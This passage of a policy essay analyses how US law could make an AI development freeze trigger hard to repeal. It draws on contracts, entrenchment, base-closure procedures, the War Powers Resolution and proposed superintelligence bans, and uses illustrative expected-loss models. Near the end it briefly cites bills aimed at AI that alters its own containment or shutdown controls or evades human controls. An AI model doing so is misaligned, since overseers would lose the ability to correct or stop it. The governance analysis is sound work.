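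Three savings institutions sued after Congress changed the banking rules in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts with them and owed damages. Congress remained free to change the rules, but the government had to bear the loss. One of the three, Glendale Federal, first won about $909 million. After appeals, the courts reduced the award to about $381 million in 2004, 15 years after the rules changed.

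A government could make similar contracts with AI companies. It might promise that if Congress repealed the law, it would repay what a company had spent preparing for a halt. If five companies had each spent $200 million, repeal would cost $1 billion, which the federal government spends in little more than an hour. Such damages would not deter Congress, particularly if they came 15 years later, but they would reassure a company that fears spending money on preparations while its rivals wait for a repeal.

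### Other ways to make repeal difficult

Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, argue that politicians can protect a policy without any special rule about repeal. They can strengthen its supporters or weaken its opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or give the decision to a friendlier institution. Franklin Roosevelt strengthened support for Social Security, the US public pension system, by having workers pay contributions towards their pensions, which made them feel entitled to the money. He boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme, although Congress could legally do so with an ordinary law.

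The methods differ in what they would require of a later majority that wanted to undo an AI commitment.

| Method | What a later US majority must do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Pass a law and pay damages | Low, unless the damages are very large |
| Agency with its own funding | Pass a law, because refusing yearly funds is not enough | Low to moderate |
| Treaty | Persuade the president to withdraw, or pass a conflicting law and leave the country in breach | Moderate |
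| Money already spent | Spend more to reverse the effect | Moderate, but only for things that last |
| Groups that would lose from repeal | Outvote them or compensate them | High if they are large and organised |
| Constitutional amendment | Win two thirds of both houses and 38 of the 50 states | Very high |

Independent funding protects an agency less than it seems to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from yearly votes in Congress. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau can draw, through a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, a president can also replace most agency heads.

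Leaving a treaty can be easier than repealing a statute, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress. But many treaties require notice. George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Six months would be a long delay during an acceleration. A rival state would also have a reason to object to a withdrawal, since it would have accepted limits in return for those on the United States.

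Spending can have effects that outlast the law behind it. If a government has installed monitoring equipment in data centres and trained inspectors, repealing the law does not remove them, and a later government could use them again. They make a halt easier to carry out, but they do not force anyone to order one.

Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that makes its climate policy last by building a constituency for it. The coalition could create tradeable pollution permits, so that companies holding them would lose money if a later Congress ended the scheme. An AI law could similarly create business for licensed auditors and makers of monitoring software, though for years these groups would be much smaller than the AI companies. The coalition might also drive polluting industries abroad, where they could no longer lobby at home. Driving AI companies abroad would put the dangerous research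 beyond the law's reach.

In American law, only a constitutional amendment can reliably bind future legislatures, and passing one would require the support of far more legislators than any AI bill has had so far. Even then, a large enough majority can change a constitutional rule, as Germany did when it amended its debt brake in 2025.

### What it would take to repeal an AI freeze

The traditional rule also limits Kydland and Prescott's suggested two-year delay on changes to economic rules. Congress could write such a delay into an AI law, but a later Congress could repeal the delay along with the law. It could also repeal the invented law with the 60 percent trigger, or any clause in it. That law's strength as a commitment therefore depends on the votes, time and publicity that an ordinary repeal requires.

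A repeal has to pass both houses, and under the Senate's long-standing rules opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Doran adds that committee chairs and party leaders can each keep a bill from reaching a vote. He calls the combined effect "soft entrenchment", meaning that it impedes a later majority without strictly binding it.

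These obstacles favour whichever policy is already in force. If Congress had to vote to start a freeze, 41 senators could prevent it. With an automatic trigger, the freeze starts without a vote and 41 senators can keep it going. Paul Kahn objected to the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit limits for relying on legislative inertia in this way. Posner and Vermeule reply that every statute does so. This inertia is probably the greatest protection against political pressure that an automatic trigger can give an AI freeze.

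Congress repeatedly cancelled its budget triggers, but it followed a 1990 law on closing military bases. An independent commission drew up a list of bases, and if the president approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days. Doran notes that the next three Congresses followed the procedure. Each list hurt a limited number of districts, and members from other districts had little reason to save the bases. An AI freeze would also hit only a few companies directly, but their investors and customers live in every district.

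Requiring any repeal to be explicit can help a little, by making it more public. The National Emergencies Act provides that no later law overrides it unless that law refers to it and states that it does so. A similar clause in an AI law would stop a court from treating a vaguely worded later statute as a repeal, but legislators could still put an explicit repeal deep in a long spending bill. Each house could adopt a rule against that, but could also waive it.

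Whether all this is enough for an acceleration that lasts months depends more on how united the opponents are than on the procedure. A narrow majority facing a hostile president might need longer than the acceleration lasts, but a large majority with the president's support could finish in days, as the British Parliament did in 2019.

A president who opposed the freeze might not need a repeal, since he could appoint a regulator who never found that a company had passed 60 percent. Restricting repeal would therefore be of little use unless someone could sue to make the regulator act.

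### Whether a harder lock would be better

Suppose courts did enforce locks, and Congress could make the freeze impossible to repeal while it lasted. In the earlier example, a prepared country loses 30 by halting and avoids harm of 60 if the danger is real. Keeping a justified freeze therefore brings a net gain of 30, while being unable to lift a mistaken one brings a loss of 30. Let e be the chance that the freeze is a mistake, and t the chance that Congress would give in to pressure and repeal a justified one. Suppose also that Congress would always repeal a mistaken freeze at once if it could.

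The lock then has an expected gain of 30t(1 − e) and an expected loss of 30e, where t is the share of justified freezes that Congress would repeal and e is the chance that a freeze is a mistake. It is worth having only if e is below t/(1 + t). If Congress would repeal half of all justified freezes, e must be below one third. If it would repeal one in five, e must be below one sixth. Even if Congress would repeal every justified freeze, the lock does more harm than good when more than half of all freezes are mistakes.

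No available indicator of self-acceleration is clearly accurate enough to pass this test, as the example of a 25 percent trigger showed. The calculation may undervalue the lock, since it leaves out companies that would prepare only because they believed the lock would hold, and since a real Congress would take time to notice a mistake. It may also overvalue the lock, because the harm from a mistaken freeze could be far greater than 30 if the freeze gave a reckless rival the lead.

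The case for locking a freeze against repeal depends on how long the freeze lasts. Congress could seldom repeal a 60-day freeze before it expired unless nearly everyone wanted to, so a short freeze already has much of the protection of a lock. If it turned out to be a mistake, the country would lose two months. A two-year freeze would give its opponents time to assemble a majority for repeal, but locking it would also lock in any mistake for two years.

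## Designs that combine rules and discretion

An automatic trigger responds to false alarms as well as true ones, while an official with a standby power may ignore a true alarm. Legislators can combine a rule with an official's judgement to reduce both kinds of error, but how much this helps depends on how often the alarm is right and how the official responds to it.

### What false alarms and missed alarms cost

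Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 percent of alarms about AI self-acceleration are true. When an alarm is true, the loss is 100 if the government does nothing and 20 if it responds. Responding to a false alarm causes a loss of 30.

An automatic trigger always responds, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24.

Suppose an official holds a standby power and uses it after half of the true alarms and a tenth of the false ones. The average loss is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60 for a true alarm and 0.1 × 30 = 3 for a false one, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 3 = 37.2. Compared with the trigger, avoiding most of the unnecessary responses saves 10.8, but not responding to half of the true alarms adds 24.

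If she used the power after a share u of the true alarms, the loss would be 0.6 × (100 − 80u) + 1.2, or 61.2 − 48u. The loss would be below 24 only if she used the power after more than 77.5 percent of the true alarms.

The ranking reverses if the alarm is unreliable. When only 10 percent of alarms are true, the trigger's expected loss is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, while the same official's is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7. The two designs do equally well when about 40 percent of alarms are true. Nobody knows whether the available indicators of self-acceleration are more reliable than that, so it makes sense to look for a design that does tolerably well in both cases.

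| Combination | Weakness it repairs |
|---|---|
| An automatic first step, with later steps left to an official | A fixed response may be the wrong one |
| A restriction that applies unless an official publicly overrides it | An official can leave a standby power unused without anyone noticing |
| A trigger that forces a vote by a deadline | Legislators can avoid a decision by never scheduling it |
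| A ban that ends when an official certifies the safeguards | A trigger may come too late or miss the danger |
| A duty to act or explain | An official can ignore a warning in silence |

### An automatic first step

The 60-day freeze described earlier is an example of the first combination, since the regulator can add stronger measures to it. The models used to justify a minimum response support this design if officials tend to do too little.

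Suppose the first 60 days of the response reveal whether the danger is real and, after a false alarm, account for 10 of the 30 lost. If the regulator then continues only if the danger is real, the expected loss is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16, compared with 24 for a fully automatic response. But if she still gives way after half of the true alarms, the loss is at least 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40, which is worse than under an ordinary standby power because the first step has added to the loss without changing anything. The first step is worth having if it gives her better evidence or makes stopping harder to justify than continuing. Legislators can help with both by giving inspectors access to the company from the first day.

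### A restriction that someone has to override

Under the second combination, the whole response begins automatically, and an official can lift it by publishing a signed order with reasons. Let a be the share of true alarms she overrides and b the share of false ones. With 60 percent of alarms true, the expected loss is

24 + 48a − 12b

The override therefore improves on the automatic trigger only if b is more than four times a. The official under the standby power did not meet this standard, since she responded to half of the true alarms and a tenth of the false ones. This is the same as overriding 50 percent of true alarms and 90 percent of false ones, so the formula again gives 37.2. Reversing the default changes nothing if officials make the same decisions. If she still overrode 90 percent of false alarms, she would have to override fewer than 22.5 percent of true ones to improve on the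 automatic trigger.

If a freeze takes effect by default, having to sign an override to lift it could change an official's decisions. An official who waits to use a standby power may share the blame for a disaster with the company, but sharing it would be much harder if she had lifted a restriction the week before. The default also makes dismissing her less useful to a president, because once the freeze has begun he needs a successor willing to sign the override.

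Suppose publicity leads her to override 10 percent of true alarms and 60 percent of false ones.

| Design | Expected loss if 60 percent of alarms are true | Expected loss if 10 percent are true |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | 24 | 29 |
| Standby power | 37.2 | 8.7 |
| Automatic trigger with a public override | 21.6 | 13.6 |

The override does slightly better than the trigger when alarms are reliable and much better when they are not, although a standby power does better still in the second case. A government that thought both levels of reliability equally likely would expect to lose 26.5 with the trigger, about 23 with the standby power and 17.6 with the override.

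These results assume that the official decides immediately. If half the cost of a needless response has already been incurred by the time she acts, each correct override saves 15 instead of 30, and b has to be more than eight times a. The restriction must also begin automatically. The EU's reversed vote on fines has never led to a fine for an excessive deficit, because the Commission still has to propose it. An AI law could avoid that problem by having the company's own report trigger the freeze.

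### Closing military bases

The US Congress has used guaranteed votes to settle a question its members preferred to avoid. Almost everyone agreed in the 1980s that the country had too many military bases, but no member wanted to lose one at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* explains that Congress created an independent commission to keep the political interests of Congress and the executive branch out of decisions about which bases to close.

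Under the 1990 law described earlier, base closures begin unless Congress passes a joint resolution rejecting the commission's whole list within 45 days. The president can return the list to the commission before accepting it (Congressional Research Service, 2019), but neither the president nor Congress can amend it to spare an individual base.

The closures go ahead if nobody asks for a vote, so their supporters do not need one. Opponents can get a vote because the law stops leaders from blocking a resolution against the closures. A shorter report by the Congressional Research Service describes how the law gives the Armed Services Committees a deadline and takes the resolution away from them if they miss it.

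The base-closure commissions of 1988, 1991, 1993 and 1995 recommended closing or realigning 97 major bases. *Military Base Closures* (Lockwood, 2002) reports that the Pentagon completed work on all 451 installations, including smaller sites, on schedule by the end of fiscal year 2001, and that it estimated the net savings at about $15.5 billion. In 2005 Representative Ray LaHood introduced a resolution that would have rejected the next list and stopped all its closures (U.S. House of Representatives, 2005). The House defeated it 324 to 85.

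Congress followed the rule in each round of base closures it started, but it could decline to start another. By 2025 it had authorised no new round, though the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) notes that the Pentagon has kept excess infrastructure for decades. An AI trigger would need to be permanent, because legislators might not renew a temporary one just when it was about to be needed.

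Two features of the base closure process would not carry over easily to an AI freeze. The president had approved each closure list, so he would probably have vetoed a resolution against it, and opponents would have needed two thirds of both houses to override him. But a president who disliked an AI freeze would sign a resolution to end it. The guaranteed vote also bypasses the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold, which is one of the best protections an automatic freeze has against repeal, so adding a guaranteed vote on the freeze's first day would weaken the freeze.

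A guaranteed vote would make more sense at the end of a 60-day freeze, on whether to extend it, or after a regulator has declined to act. Congress could then not drop the matter without a recorded vote. The deadline should be counted in calendar days. The 45-day period for base closures excludes recesses of more than three days, so a long summer break could stretch it to nearly three months. Either house can also change the fast-track procedure for itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Consideration of a BRAC Commission Report*.

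### A deadline that did not end a war

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 has a stricter default than the base-closure law. Once a president notifies Congress of hostilities, he has 60 days to end them or get its approval, plus up to 30 more to withdraw troops safely. If Congress does nothing, the fighting is supposed to stop.

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and the administration notified Congress on 2 March, so the deadline fell on 1 May. On 30 April the Senate voted 50 to 47 against a resolution to end the war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026). Congress had not authorised the war either, so the president's time under the law ran out the next day.

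The administration argued that it had not. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a hearing that a ceasefire "pauses or stops" the clock, as OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026) reports. President Trump went further in a letter of 1 May, declaring that the hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire of 7 April. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* rejects this reading and treats the war as a continuing violation. Earlier presidents had found other ways around the limit. According to Lawfare, some argued that their reports to Congress came under a different part of the law and never started the clock. In 2011 the Obama administration denied that its bombing of Libya amounted to "hostilities".

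Opinion in Congress then shifted. On 19 May the Senate voted 50–47 to take a withdrawal resolution out of committee (Anderson 2026, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*), and in June the House also voted against the war. But Congress was still far from being able to stop it, as PolitiFact explained. The president can veto a binding resolution, so both houses would probably have to vote twice to end a war they had never approved (Defense One 2026).

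The War Powers Resolution differs from the base closures mainly in who carries out the default. The Pentagon wanted to close bases, so it closed them when Congress did nothing. A president who has started a war usually wants to continue it, and he also judges whether hostilities exist. Courts have dismissed lawsuits from members of Congress who tried to enforce the resolution's 60-day deadline. A law could provide that an AI company's permission to run automated research expires after 60 days unless Congress renews it. But if the president alone decided whether the company was still doing "automated research", he could let the work continue by declaring that it had stopped. The law would need a published figure to settle that question, a duty that falls directly on the company, and somebody with the right to sue.

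### Bans that end when an official approves

Under every design so far, governments act only after an alarm. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would instead restrict development first and let officials decide when to lift part of the restriction.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a process for reviewing models. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before development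 and obtain approval before public deployment. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first trait is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research. If the sponsors are right, the ban would apply to products that companies already sell. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement until people have better control of the situation.

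Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is closer to that narrower idea. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal guardrails existed and an agency had approved the activity. Independent auditors inside each leading company would report directly to the agency, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

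Both proposed bans avoid the need for an indicator that gives timely warning. They also shift the burden of delay onto companies. When the EU's technical standards ran late, companies gained time before their duties began. Under either ban, companies would have to wait for the government to finish its rules, so they would have a strong reason to help it finish or to lobby for weak rules.

That makes the process for lifting the ban its weak point, because a government tempted to abandon the ban could instead approve activities too early. The president could appoint an agency head who wrote lenient rules within weeks, and Khanna's second condition, approval of the particular activity, would be little obstacle if the same agency head granted it. A president who wanted the ban to last could instead leave the rules unfinished. Legislators could limit both risks by stating what the safeguards must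 achieve, requiring the agency to publish the auditors' findings before it approves anything, and setting a date by which it must rule on an application.

The U.S. Senate text of the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 gives an agency head less discretion. Developers could not deploy an advanced system unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme and supplied the required information. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the restriction covers only deployment, so a company could keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

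### The objection to banning first

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a think tank that favours rapid innovation, opposed the Sanders–Casar bill as soon as its sponsors announced it. It argues that the country would lose medical advances, productivity and lower prices, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. It also expects that China would continue developing AI and gain a decisive lead, and that the danger would not fall.

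With the earlier numbers, a ban that applies before any alarm loses 20 if the research is dangerous and 30 if it is not. If p is the probability of danger, the expected loss is 20p + 30(1 − p), compared with 100p if nobody restricts anything. The ban is better if p is above 30/110, or about 27 percent. Calling the risks speculative amounts to saying that p is below this threshold. Larger lost benefits would increase the 30, which raises the threshold. If research in China would cause half of the avoided harm anyway, the ban's loss when the research is dangerous rises from 20 to 60, and p has to be above about 43 percent for the ban to be better.

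ITIF's point about China is strongest against the permanent ban, because the ban would not wait for the international agreements that the bill would direct the government to seek. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants strict regulation, writes in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the United States may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but he opposes a permanent one that it imposes alone.

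The same objection has less force against a ban on self-improvement alone, because companies could still sell existing models and use them in medicine, though they would develop new ones more slowly. The size of the slowdown is hard to estimate because it depends on how much AI already speeds up their research. If that effect is small, the ban would harm companies less but also prevent less self-acceleration.

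### A duty to act or explain

The last combination, which changes the least, resembles the duty to decide described earlier, except that an official has to publish reasons only if she does not act on a warning. US transport law has a duty of this kind. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give detailed reasons for any refusal.

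Under the *FRONTIER Act*, auditors must refer a dangerous model to a Secretary, but the Secretary does not have to respond. This kind of warning could also come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, IFP proposes that Congress give the Center at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

If 60 percent of alarms were true, a duty to explain waiting would work better than an automatic trigger only if it led the official to act on more than 77.5 percent of true alarms, up from 50 percent, while still ignoring most false ones. She might instead act on almost every alarm to avoid an awkward public explanation. If she acted on 80 percent of true alarms and 40 percent of false ones, the expected loss would fall from 37.2 to 26.4. If only 10 percent of alarms were true, the same behavior would raise the expected loss from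 8.7 to 14.4. Legislators could reduce this bias toward acting by requiring reasons for acting as well as for waiting.

### Who would write the law

Choosing among these designs takes technical knowledge and agreement between committees that each control part of the subject. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that the danger from automated AI research is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively through a joint select committee, which brings together members of both houses for a particular task.

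The idea gained support after Democrats won both houses in the November midterms. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, proposing a select committee on AI and asking them to consider banning recursive self-improvement. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee and a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human controls (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a commission that includes people from outside government, like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001.

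A government that creates a committee to write a trigger still has no trigger, and could use the committee to put off the decision. Congress tried to prevent this with its 2011 committee on budget savings by guaranteeing the committee's bill a vote in both houses by 23 December, without amendments. The members could not agree on a bill, so there was nothing to vote on. Congress could give a committee on AI the same guarantee and also require both houses to vote on a fallback text, such as the 60-day freeze, if the members failed to agree.
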